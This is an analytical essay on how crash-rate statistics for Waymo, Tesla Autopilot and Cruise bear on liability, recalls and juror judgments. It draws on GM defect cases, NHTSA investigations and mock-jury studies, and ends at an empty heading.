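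The biggest difficulty is that people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Suppose every car has 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 2 on other roads, whether or not Autopilot is on. If drivers do 90 percent of their Autopilot miles on highways, they will have 0.65 crashes per million miles with it on. If ordinary drivers do only 30 percent of their miles on highways, they will have 1.55. Autopilot would then appear to prevent 58 percent of crashes, even though it has no effect in this example.

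Teslas are also newer than the average American car, and the insurance study of Waymo suggests that newer cars have fewer claims anyway. It is also unclear whether Tesla counts the same crashes on both sides of the comparison, as Mendel Singer complained at the *Benavides* trial. Tesla's figure for human drivers, one crash per 652,000 miles, works out to 1.5 per million. That is below the national rate of 1.9 police-reported crashes per million, so Tesla's figure probably leaves some crashes out. Not leaving out the same kinds of crashes for its own cars could badly skew the comparison.

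Even a comparison that perfectly matched roads, cars and crashes would not isolate the software's effect on the crash rate, because a human supervises the software. If Autopilot steers toward a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel in time, those miles count as safe Autopilot miles. Drivers can also switch it off when the road gets difficult. But IIHS warns that supervising such a system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much, so some crashes may happen only because the system was on.

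Tesla improved its method in November 2025, when it began to publish separate highway and non-highway figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its more capable driver-assistance system, alongside figures for manually driven Teslas. This accounts for much of the difference in roads and cars, but not for the effect of the supervising driver.

Tesla's driverless taxis would avoid that problem, but they had driven only 380,000 miles by late July 2026, according to 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese news item that summarizes an Electrek article. Even if they had had no police-reportable crashes, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of 7.9 crashes per million miles, nearly twice the human rate in the IIHS study.

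### Using the figures in a dispute

After the IIHS study came out, Jonathan Adkins, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, said these technologies should be judged "by consistent data collected over millions of miles" and not by an "isolated incident". This is good advice for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but a lawsuit is nearly always about an isolated incident, so the usefulness of Waymo's data depends on what the court has to decide.

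| Question | What Waymo's data show |
|---|---|
| Does the fleet injure fewer people than human drivers, as Utah's law requires? | Almost certainly, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes |
| Was it twice as safe in testing before sale, as Geistfeld requires? | Not directly, because these miles came after launch |
| Is it ten times safer, as Families for Safe Streets proposed? | Yes for serious crashes (95 percent fewer), no for all injury crashes (82 percent fewer) |
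| Has it moved risk onto pedestrians? | Apparently not, with 93 percent fewer pedestrian injury crashes |
| Does it cause fewer deaths? | Probably, but the fleet has driven too few miles to show it directly |
| Did this taxi drive carefully? | Nothing; the court needs the taxi's log |

The IIHS study helps Waymo mainly as an outside check, since a jury may distrust figures that the defendant compiled. It can't support a similar claim by Cruise or Zoox. Tesla's older figures can show roughly how often Teslas crash with Autopilot on, but not that Autopilot makes driving safer, and a court should probably be reluctant to admit them as evidence that it does.

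Plaintiffs can use the same data. Waymo's downloadable files identify the federal report for every crash the company counts, so an injured pedestrian's lawyer could look for similar earlier crashes. A lawyer suing Tesla would have much more trouble, because Understanding AI found that Tesla redacts almost all the important information from its federal crash reports, including the description of what happened.

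## What regulators did when companies pointed to the average

A good overall crash rate does not stop NHTSA from seeking a recall over a specific defect. Two government lawsuits against General Motors (GM) in the 1970s established most of what the agency has to prove. Carmakers have answered later accusations with favorable averages, and robotaxi companies now do the same, usually without much success.

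### How many failures make a defect

Between 1960 and 1965 GM made about 200,000 pickup trucks with a type of wheel that sometimes broke. The government collected statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 failed wheels. GM blamed owners for overloading their trucks, often with heavy campers. In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), usually called the *Wheels* case, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that a vehicle is defective if it is subject to "a significant number of failures in normal operation".

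The number of failures can be significant even if it is a tiny share of the total, as long as it is more than trivial. GM had fitted 810,000 of these wheels, and the owners' statements covered about one in 1,900 of them. A government statistician estimated that a fuller survey would have found 1,503 failures, which is still fewer than one in 500.

If a part should last as long as the vehicle, the government doesn't have to explain why it keeps failing. The company can defend itself by showing that owners abused their vehicles in ways it could not have foreseen, but ordinary overloading and neglect don't count. The court sent the case back because it was unclear whether the overloading went beyond what the company could have foreseen. It also said that regulators must weigh safety against cost in a "commonsense" way, so a carmaker need not build brakes that never wear out. The test does not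 depend on how often the trucks crashed compared with other vehicles.

### When a risk is unreasonable

The government must also show that a defect creates an unreasonable risk of accidents. The second case, the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), concerned the pitman arm, a part that helps transfer steering-wheel movement to the front wheels. GM accepted that the arms in its 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs were defective but argued that they broke only in slow, high-stress maneuvers such as parking. Its expert predicted that broken arms in the roughly 40,000 cars still in use would cause two more injuries, with less than a 1 percent chance of a death.

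The trial judge found for GM because its expert expected almost nobody to get hurt, but the appeals court reversed the decision. GM had sold six times as many replacement arms for these cars as for those of adjacent years. Some arms had broken while people were driving, and a driver loses control of the car when that happens. The court considered those facts enough to show an unreasonable risk despite the forecast.

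Judge Leventhal, who dissented in part, would have let a company answer with statistics if they were good enough, but he thought GM's were not. The company had known about the failures for years and could have asked dealers and owners about each one. Instead, it relied on the low number of complaints. He added that if the problem had come to light when the cars were new, the government could have acted without waiting to see how many people it hurt. His point applies well to driving software because every new version starts with no record.

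### The X-car brakes

GM made its best use of an average a decade later. The government claimed that the rear wheels of GM's 1980 X-cars, about 1.1 million small cars, locked too early under braking and could make the cars spin. By February 1985, NHTSA had more than 4,000 complaints that it attributed to this problem, and hardly any about most other models.

GM compared crash rates using two NHTSA databases and records from ten states. X-cars crashed no more often than rival cars, and usually less often. The government replied that crashes caused by locked rear wheels were rare and would be hidden among the much larger number caused by driver error.

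This is a strong objection to overall crash rates. Suppose a million cars have 50,000 crashes a year and a brake fault causes 200 of them. Removing the fault would lower the total by 0.4 percent, too little to notice. But GM had also compared skidding crashes, crashes on wet or snowy roads, and skids in Michigan that ended in a side impact. If 2,000 of the 50,000 crashes were skids, the fault would account for a tenth of them, and a comparison with similar cars might well reveal it.

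In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), Judge Jackson of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for GM. He accepted that the crash rates supported the company "to the extent that statistical incidence can ever prove specific events", but he relied mainly on engineering tests. GM and NHTSA had measured the brakes of 103 X-cars, and GM had tested 255 competing cars. In each group of competitors, more than half the cars tended to lock their rear wheels first. The X-cars were less prone to do so, and the government never identified a component that caused the problem.

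The proposed remedy also had a safety drawback. NHTSA wanted GM to shift more of the braking to the front wheels, but a car that locks its front wheels needs more distance to stop. At 30 miles per hour on a slippery road, an X-car needed 84 feet to stop with its front wheels locked and 67 feet with its rear wheels locked. The judge therefore had no clear reason to think the change would make the cars safer.

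The D.C. Circuit affirmed the decision in *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988). It distinguished the earlier cases, in which the record "abounded with broken wheels and failed pitman arms". The X-car complaints came from drivers who had skidded, and a car can skid for many reasons unrelated to its brakes.

### Fuel tanks in pickups and Jeeps

GM's pickups from 1973 to 1987 carried their fuel tanks outside the frame, where a side impact could rupture them. GM said the trucks met the federal standard for fuel leaks and were about as safe overall as other pickups. In October 1994 Transportation Secretary Federico Peña made an initial finding that the trucks were defective, citing about 150 deaths in side-impact fires. Because his finding concerned one kind of crash, GM could not rebut it with the trucks' overall safety record.

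GM still avoided a recall. In December 1994 it agreed to spend about $51 million on safety programs, and the government closed the case. GM had a serious legal argument because its trucks complied with the fuel-leak standard, and a court fight could have taken years. Peña defended the settlement partly by arguing that the programs would save lives. The government had in effect accepted a benefit to other people instead of a repair for the trucks' owners.

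In June 2013, NHTSA asked Chrysler to recall 2.7 million older Jeep Grand Cherokees and Liberties, whose fuel tanks sat behind the rear axle. The agency linked the design to 51 deaths in rear-impact fires. Chrysler refused, saying that such crashes occurred less than once in every million years of vehicle operation and that comparable vehicles had similar rates.

At one crash per million vehicle-years, 2.7 million Jeeps would have 2.7 such crashes a year, or about 40 over 15 years. The company's figure was therefore compatible with roughly the number of deaths that worried the regulator. NHTSA also disputed the comparison with other vehicles, and said the Jeeps did worse than nearly all similar vehicles in this type of crash.

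Two weeks later, Chrysler agreed to recall about 1.56 million of the vehicles and fit trailer hitches to protect the tanks in low-speed impacts, though it still denied they were defective. In 2015 a Georgia jury awarded $150 million to the family of Remington Walden, a four-year-old who died in a Grand Cherokee fire. The judge cut the award to $40 million.

### Autopilot and the 40 percent

The best-known average in an investigation of automated driving came from NHTSA's own report. On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model S on a Florida highway when a truck turned across his path. Neither he nor the car braked, and he died when the car went under the trailer. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month.

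Tesla responded that this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles of driving with Autopilot, while Americans overall averaged one every 94 million miles. One death is too few to support that comparison, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the Autopilot rate runs from about one death per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion.

NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. It concluded that the emergency brakes of that period were not designed to respond to a vehicle crossing the road, and that Brown should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds. The agency also reported that after Tesla installed Autosteer, crashes severe enough to deploy an airbag fell from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles, a drop of almost 40 percent. Tesla and its supporters cited this figure for the next two years as a government finding that Autopilot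 saved lives.

Quality Control Systems, a small statistical firm in Maryland, had to sue the government to get the underlying data. Its 2019 paper, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, reported that mileage was missing for most of the 43,781 cars. For many cars, nobody had recorded the mileage when Autosteer was installed, and NHTSA left out the unrecorded miles but still counted the crashes that happened over them.

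Suppose a group of cars has one crash per million miles both before and after Autosteer is installed. The cars drive 100 million miles before installation and have 100 crashes, but the records include only 60 million of those miles, so the earlier crash rate appears to be 1.67 per million miles. If the records after installation are complete, Autosteer appears to have cut the crash rate by 40 percent.

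Only 5,714 cars had complete mileage data. Among these, the crash rate rose by 59 percent after Autosteer was installed, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Tesla correctly objected that the firm had ignored most of the fleet, since these cars made up only 13 percent of it. They may also have been unusual, so the rise is poor evidence that Autosteer was dangerous. But the reanalysis removed the basis for saying that Autosteer prevented 40 percent of crashes.

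The comparison also covered all driving before and after Tesla installed Autosteer, whether or not the driver was using it, and better mileage data would not have fixed that weakness. NHTSA itself said in 2018 that it had not assessed how effective the technology was.

NHTSA also gave engineering reasons for closing the case, so it is hard to tell how much the figure influenced the decision. In 2021 it opened a new investigation after Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. That investigation focused on whether Tesla did enough to keep drivers attentive, and led to the December 2023 recall of about two million cars. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse played an apparent role. Under the *Wheels* test, a company can't excuse failures by blaming misuse it should have expected, so blaming inattentive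 drivers was a weaker defense for Tesla against a recall than against a lawsuit.

### Cruise and the pedestrian under the car

In September 2023 Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, published a comparison of its cars with human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. Its cars had 65 percent fewer collisions overall during their first million driverless miles, and 74 percent fewer collisions that carried a meaningful risk of injury.

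Within days, on October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not recognize that she was underneath.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, suspended Cruise's permits on October 24. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise did not initially show it the video of the dragging, though Cruise disputed this.

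The DMV could reach its decision without rejecting Cruise's crash rate. Even if the cars had fewer collisions than human drivers, they might all have driven off with somebody underneath in the same situation. Cruise soon recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a collision. The dispute over the video also made Cruise's other reports harder to trust. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The case therefore can't show how the DMV would have treated a company that had the same fault but was open about it.

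### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo has a much better record and better data to support it. Its trouble with school buses is a clearer test of how well an average works as a defense, because nobody was hurt and the alleged fault was specific. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing, and stay stopped until it finishes.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus, according to Michigan Public (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

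In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to an August 2025 software release that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars also avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to the filing, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on. Waymo said the behavior had appeared only with the August release, so the many millions of miles its cars had driven before then could not have revealed it.

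Waymo finished installing a fix on November 17. A week later, NHTSA asked the company whether it would file a recall for the fix and whether it had stopped driving during school pickup and drop-off times, as the Austin district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo kept driving during those times. On December 2, its Safety Board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, among other information, and decided on a recall anyway.

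When Waymo announced the recall of 3,067 vehicles, it still cited its average safety record. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that the company said its cars had "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians" than human drivers, but that high standards meant recognizing when their behavior should be better. Waymo used the figure to defend its reputation rather than to resist the recall.

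### The wrong answer on January 12

The violations continued. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The bus had its red lights on and its stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and three human drivers then passed the bus in another lane.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the software: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver passed the bus. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the stop arms were still out. Another driver followed it.

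People were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus, which supports Waymo's argument that human drivers set a low standard around school buses. But Waymo's car broke the law because of an answer from a person the company had assigned to help with this kind of uncertainty. Correcting the August software would not have prevented the violation. To reduce such mistakes, Waymo could have trained its assistants better, shown them a clearer view, or programmed the car to stay stopped when its sensor data contradicted their answer.

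The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the finding. The NTSB had established what the assistant answered, but not the probable cause. According to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*, the agency later began investigating another violation, which occurred on March 25. It does not appear to have published a probable cause for any of the incidents.

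### Are Waymo's cars better than people around school buses?

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that he was confident Waymo was safer around school buses than human drivers. He also noted that none of the incidents had involved a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). By then the Austin district had counted about two dozen violations.

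In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman reached the opposite conclusion, with a rough estimate that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than people at obeying school bus laws. Both conclusions could be right, because a car that passes a school bus illegally may still detect a child and stop in time. Waymo said in its recall filing that its sensors for detecting and avoiding people kept working throughout these incidents.

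The number of violations alone doesn't show whether human drivers or Waymo's cars break the law more often. School Bus Fleet reports that the Austin district recorded thousands of violations in the school year, and that human drivers committed the vast majority. If, hypothetically, people committed 4,000 and Waymo's cars 24, comparing their rates would still require knowing what share of the traffic that meets stopped buses is Waymo's.

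| Waymo's share of vehicles that meet a stopped bus | Waymo's violation rate compared with people's |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40 percent lower |
| 1 in 170 | About the same |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 times as high |

Waymo would need to publish how often its cars meet stopped buses for anyone to check its claim properly.

Austin also finds violations more easily than most cities because its buses have cameras. Koopman points out that reports from Atlanta depended on somebody catching the violations as they happened. A low number of reports from a city without bus cameras may therefore mean very little, much as Judge Leventhal said of the few complaints about Cadillac steering.

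Koopman thinks a person who committed dozens of these violations would probably have lost their license. The comparison is a bit unfair, since a fleet encounters far more school buses than one driver. But one update can correct the whole fleet, so it is reasonable to ask the company to stop driving near schools until it fixes a known fault.

### Did the fix work?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the December recall adequately fixed the problem. Most of the incidents it had identified came after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete.

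The fix may still have worked. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it, and the period afterward was much longer. If there were, for example, 12 violations in the first eight weeks and 13 in the next 28 weeks of school, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by 69 percent. NHTSA withheld the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers.

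Even a 69 percent improvement might not satisfy the regulator, because a recall is supposed to remedy the defect. The January incident suggests that the cars could pass a bus for more than one reason. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police don't issue a citation for every violation.

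If the dispute reached court, Waymo would have a harder time than GM did over the X-cars. A driver who skids can't tell whether the brakes were at fault, but a video of a car passing a stopped bus shows the failure. The government might cite *Wheels* to argue that enough such videos prove a defect, even if it can't explain every one. No court appears to have decided how *Wheels* applies to driving software.

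### Closed freeway lanes

California restricted Waymo in November 2026 over a different fault, again without waiting for an injury. Its cars had repeatedly driven into freeway lanes closed for construction. In June the company had already recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis over a similar problem (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. A Waymo also tried to overtake police cars that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway.

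The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo emphasized that the construction-zone incidents near Burlingame had caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company then suspended freeway trips in its other markets. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the California restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems.

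*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo had issued two recalls by November 30, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signaled them to. Rivers contrasts these faults with Waymo's claim of 95 percent fewer serious crashes. Waymo's cars could have these faults and still have fewer serious crashes, but the claim is particularly weak evidence here because the human benchmark behind it leaves out freeways.

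Waymo could have made a better statistical argument about the harm the remedy would do. Its cars now have to make the same trips on ordinary streets, where crashes are generally more common per mile. If Waymo could show that this will injure more people than the cars would have endangered in construction zones, the DMV would have a reason to choose a narrower restriction, such as barring the cars only from freeways with planned roadworks. The same kind of evidence helped GM in the X-car case.

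### When an average helped

GM won the X-car case with data comparing its cars to similar cars in the kind of crash that concerned the government. Its test results supported the same conclusion, and the government could not identify a faulty part. Companies with only an overall average have done worse when the regulator could identify a specific fault.

| Case | Specific fault | Did the proposed remedy endanger others? | Outcome |
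|---|---|---|---|
| X-cars, 1987 | None proved | Possibly, through longer stopping distances | GM won |
| GM pickups, 1994 | Tanks outside the frame | No clear evidence | Safety programs, no recall |
| Jeeps, 2013 | Tanks behind the rear axle | No clear evidence | Partial recall |
| Autopilot, 2017 | None found | No remedy proposed | Case closed |
| Cruise, 2023 | Driving on after hitting a person | No clear evidence | Permits suspended |
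| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Driving on before the bus had finished | No clear evidence | Recall, under review |
| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | Entering closed lanes | Possibly, by moving trips to city streets | Freeway ban and recall |

The pickup settlement is the main exception, and the federal fuel-leak standard probably influenced it more than the trucks' overall safety did. The table also leaves out cases that never became public. An agency may sometimes decide not to open an investigation because of a good safety record, and that decision would leave little evidence.

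Regulators have also let a fleet keep running while its maker fixed a fault. NHTSA did not take Waymo's cars off the road over how they drove around school buses, and California's November order covered only freeways. A good average safety record may well make such limited responses more likely, though neither agency appears to have given it as a reason.

### Is there a federal human benchmark?

As of early December 2026, no federal law or NHTSA rule appears to set a safety benchmark for automated cars based on human drivers. A company doesn't have to prove its fleet is safer than human drivers before putting it on the road, and proving it doesn't protect the company from a recall. The SELF DRIVE Act would require safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, but it had not become law as of the latest reports.

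Koopman has suggested a federal road test instead. It would cover school buses, stop signs, red lights, crosswalks and railway crossings. He acknowledges that a car could pass and still be dangerous elsewhere, but he thinks the test would keep clearly incapable vehicles off the road. It would also give NHTSA a firmer basis for a recall if cars that passed later broke the same rules in traffic.

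## How jurors and the public respond to a good safety record

Jurors may believe a company's safety record without changing their verdict, because people can accept a probability without being willing to act on it. The psychologist Gary Wells showed this in a 1992 paper, "Naked statistical evidence of liability". Some mock jurors learned that there was an 80 percent chance the defendant had committed the act. Others received evidence, which was 80 percent reliable, that the defendant had committed it. Both groups put the probability at about 80 percent, but they reached different verdicts. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé called this the Wells effect and tested explanations for it in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (1999).

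Other researchers later reproduced the effect with the Blue Bus case. It may occur because people can picture the other company's bus more easily when the evidence is a market share than when a witness names Blue Bus. Philosophers have offered more complex explanations, using ideas such as sensitivity.

It is unclear what this means for the aggregate defense, because the mock jurors' reluctance to rely on a frequency protected the defendant, whereas a taxi company wants jurors to rely on one. The fleet's record will do little for the company if jurors discount frequencies whoever offers them, but jurors who are only reluctant to condemn someone based on a frequency may still be willing to excuse the company because of its record.

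### A radiologist who overrules the AI

A 2025 randomized study in *NEJM AI* tested whether an overall error rate can change how people assign blame in an individual case. The 1,334 participants were adults living in the United States, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. They judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan, and were more likely to hold him liable if an AI system had detected it. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, warned in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that this could leave a radiologist worse off than without AI.

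The researchers also told some participants how often the AI was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that this information softened participants' harsher judgments of radiologists who had disagreed with the AI.

One figure was the false discovery rate, the share of the AI's alerts that are false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a brain bleed, and the AI flags 18 of them along with 162 healthy scans. Then 90 percent of its alerts are false, and a radiologist who dismisses one is usually right. Yet a radiologist who dismissed one of the 18 correct alerts looks careless to someone who doesn't know about the false alarms.

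The participants were therefore using the rate sensibly, to decide how much an alert should have worried a careful doctor. Fried's argument about Otis Boone is similar, in that a high error rate undermines the evidence against the defendant. The aggregate defense would instead require telling jurors that this radiologist misses fewer bleeds than most.

The defendant was also a doctor who had disagreed with the AI, so the study shows little about how jurors would treat the AI's maker. A false discovery rate of 90 percent would help the doctor's defense but reflect badly on the maker.

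In 2026 Bernstein and colleagues published a follow-up experiment about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75 percent of mock jurors found him at fault if he had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, but only 53 percent if he had read it twice. The second reading did not help the patient, so these jurors seem to have cared about how careful he was with this scan. AJMC (2026) points out that the experiment cannot predict the outcomes of real cases.

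### Judges who heard that the records were equal

*Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) reports a closer test for automated cars. The study gave 967 judges, mostly American trial judges, short written cases in which glare from a mirrored building caused a taxi to hit a pedestrian. Half the judges read that a person was driving, and half that the taxi drove itself. The judges also read that self-driving and human-driven cars had similar accident rates.

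In the first experiment, 531 judges divided the fault between the taxi company and the pedestrian, who was jaywalking and had glanced at her phone. In the second, the company accepted full liability for hitting a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and 436 other judges only had to set an award for pain and suffering. About a fifth of them gave no figure.

| Result | Human driver | Self-driving taxi |
|---|---|---|
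| Average share of fault assigned to the taxi company | 43 percent | 52 percent |
| Judges who assigned it at least half the fault | 51 percent | 67 percent |
| Average award | $256,000 | $330,000 |
| Median award | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Judges who awarded nothing | 13 percent | 6 percent |

The difference in fault can decide whether the pedestrian gets any money. In the states where these judges sat, a plaintiff who is more at fault than the defendant recovers nothing. If her losses were $10,000, a judge who assigned 52 percent of the fault to the taxi company would award her $5,200, and one who assigned 43 percent would award her nothing.

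The difference in awards is less clear because a few very large awards raised the averages, but it was still statistically significant when Rachlinski and Wistrich used a method suited to skewed data.

Some judges also read the human driver's name. They put 39 percent of the fault on the company when the driver was named Brad and 47 percent when she was named Bonnie, but that difference was not statistically significant. The difference between Bonnie and the self-driving taxi was not significant either.

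Judges in the experiment treated the two drivers differently even after being told that their records were equal. Every judge received this information, so the experiment can't show whether it had any effect. It also can't show how judges would respond to a much better record. A direct test would tell some randomly chosen mock jurors that the fleet injures 60 percent fewer people and tell the rest nothing about its record.

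### Crashes that somebody else caused

People sometimes blame automation even when another driver caused the crash. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a driving-simulator study in which another car was clearly at fault. Participants who drove manually blamed the other car, but those using an automated system blamed the system. In another study, participants assigned more responsibility to a self-driving car than to a human-driven one, even when a third party had caused the accident.

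This could matter a great deal to Waymo, since other road users ran into its cars in most of the injury and airbag crashes that Understanding AI examined. Marchant and Bazzi give an early example involving GM. In December 2017, a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, collided with one of the company's self-driving cars in San Francisco. The police report blamed only him, but he sued, and GM settled. Marchant and Bazzi doubt that a lawyer would have taken his case if he had collided with an ordinary car.

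However, people are sometimes right to blame a car that somebody else hit, because a robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly can contribute to a rear-end crash. Koopman makes this point in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* and also objects to letting a company assign blame when it has data that nobody else can see. Waymo's cars, at least, have fewer rear-end injury crashes than its human benchmark predicts.

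Studies conflict on whether people blame the driver or the machine more when the two share the driving. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) states its finding in the title. *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver* (Society for Risk Analysis) describes a study of partly automated cars that found the opposite. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that people may blame the driver more when control is shared because they think the machine is better at driving. The *Benavides* jury also blamed the driver more, assigning him two-thirds of the responsibility.

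### How much safer do people want the cars to be?

In the RAND model, cars that are 10 percent safer than the average driver save many lives, but only if people use them. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough*, surveyed 1,745 Americans. They asked 873 respondents how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in one, and asked the other 872 the same question about a human ride-sharing driver. Only 11 percent of those asked about a self-driving car would accept one that was 10 percent safer than the average driver.

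People who gave their own driving higher ratings demanded safer cars. The median respondent thought that 66 percent of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did.

A majority of drivers can be much safer than the average. Imagine ten drivers, nine of whom have one crash each while the tenth has 21. The total is 30, and it would drop to ten if everyone drove like the nine. Each of the nine could then truthfully say that copying them would eliminate two-thirds of crashes. Crashes are surely spread more evenly among real drivers, but the fact that most drivers give this answer doesn't alone prove that people overrate themselves.

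Shariff and colleagues asked 896 people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than, and the median answer was 76 percent. Only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, however uneven their crash rates are.

A third study also divided its participants, 1,925 people recruited online, into a group asked about a self-driving car and a group asked about a human driver. On average, the first group wanted the car to be safer than 79 percent of drivers, while the second wanted the person to be safer than 68 percent. The researchers told half the participants that most people overrate themselves. These participants rated their own driving about 12 percentage points lower and demanded less from human drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars did not change detectably. An inflated view of their own driving therefore can't fully explain why people hold self-driving cars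 to a higher standard.

Marchant and Bazzi cite a survey in China that found even higher public demands. People there would tolerate automated cars that were four to five times safer than human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they reduced existing traffic risks about a hundredfold. Waymo, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes, is between five and six times safer on that measure, so it meets the threshold for tolerance but falls far short of the one for broad acceptance.

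These answers are poor evidence about verdicts, because someone who refuses to ride in a car might still excuse its maker for a crash. They may not even predict who will ride. Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that the choices were hypothetical and that nervous passengers often become comfortable once in the car.

### Are juries as harsh as Marchant and Bazzi predicted?

In 2020 Marchant and Bazzi predicted that jurors would be particularly harsh on automated vehicles, awarding larger and more frequent punitive damages than in earlier car cases. They accepted that a good safety record could help, since jurors who understand that the cars reduce deaths should be less inclined to punish an occasional failure. But they thought other reactions would often outweigh this, including fear of an unfamiliar technology and hindsight, which makes an accident look easy to prevent.

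One of those reactions is betrayal aversion, a strong dislike of harm from something that is supposed to protect people. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants awarded larger punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. Participants also preferred a vaccine with a 2 percent chance of not working to one with a 1 percent chance of not working and a 0.01 percent chance of itself causing harm, though the total risk was nearly twice as high. A company that advertises its cars as lifesavers may provoke this reaction when one of them hurts somebody.

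Jurors may also punish a company for weighing lives against costs. In 1999 a jury awarded $4.9 billion against GM after people suffered severe burns in a fuel-tank fire. The jurors had seen an old memo arguing that the cost of a safer tank, which would have been $8.59 per vehicle, outweighed the benefit. In later experiments, mock jurors imposed punitive damages more often on companies that had done a cost-benefit analysis, and awarded more when the company had correctly placed a higher value on life. This is worrying because a company needs such an analysis to choose between a braking setting that injures five people and one that injures eight.

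Marchant and Bazzi expected manufacturers to benefit from another common error, ignoring how much activity produced the accidents. In one experiment, people judged a chemical company with two accidents in 10,000 trips to be no more reckless than one with two in 50,000. A company with few accidents in total looks good to jurors who make this error, but the advantage disappears as a fleet grows. If the toy fleet halved its injury rate while driving ten times as far, its injuries would rise from 40 to 200 a year, and jurors who looked only at the count would think it had become much more dangerous.

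The Autopilot verdicts give mixed support to the prediction. The $200 million in punitive damages in *Benavides* fits it, but the jury in the earlier Riverside trial found for Tesla. These cases are a poor test because Tesla has settled others and a human was supposed to be supervising the car. The *Benavides* jurors also heard that Tesla knew drivers misused Autopilot. Marchant and Bazzi say that failing to act on a known problem may be the greatest risk factor for punitive damages, so the award may not reflect fear of AI.

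They advise manufacturers to claim only the safety improvement they can support, say plainly that their cars will sometimes make mistakes, and promise to fix those mistakes across the fleet. This advice seems sensible on this evidence.

### Is this bias?

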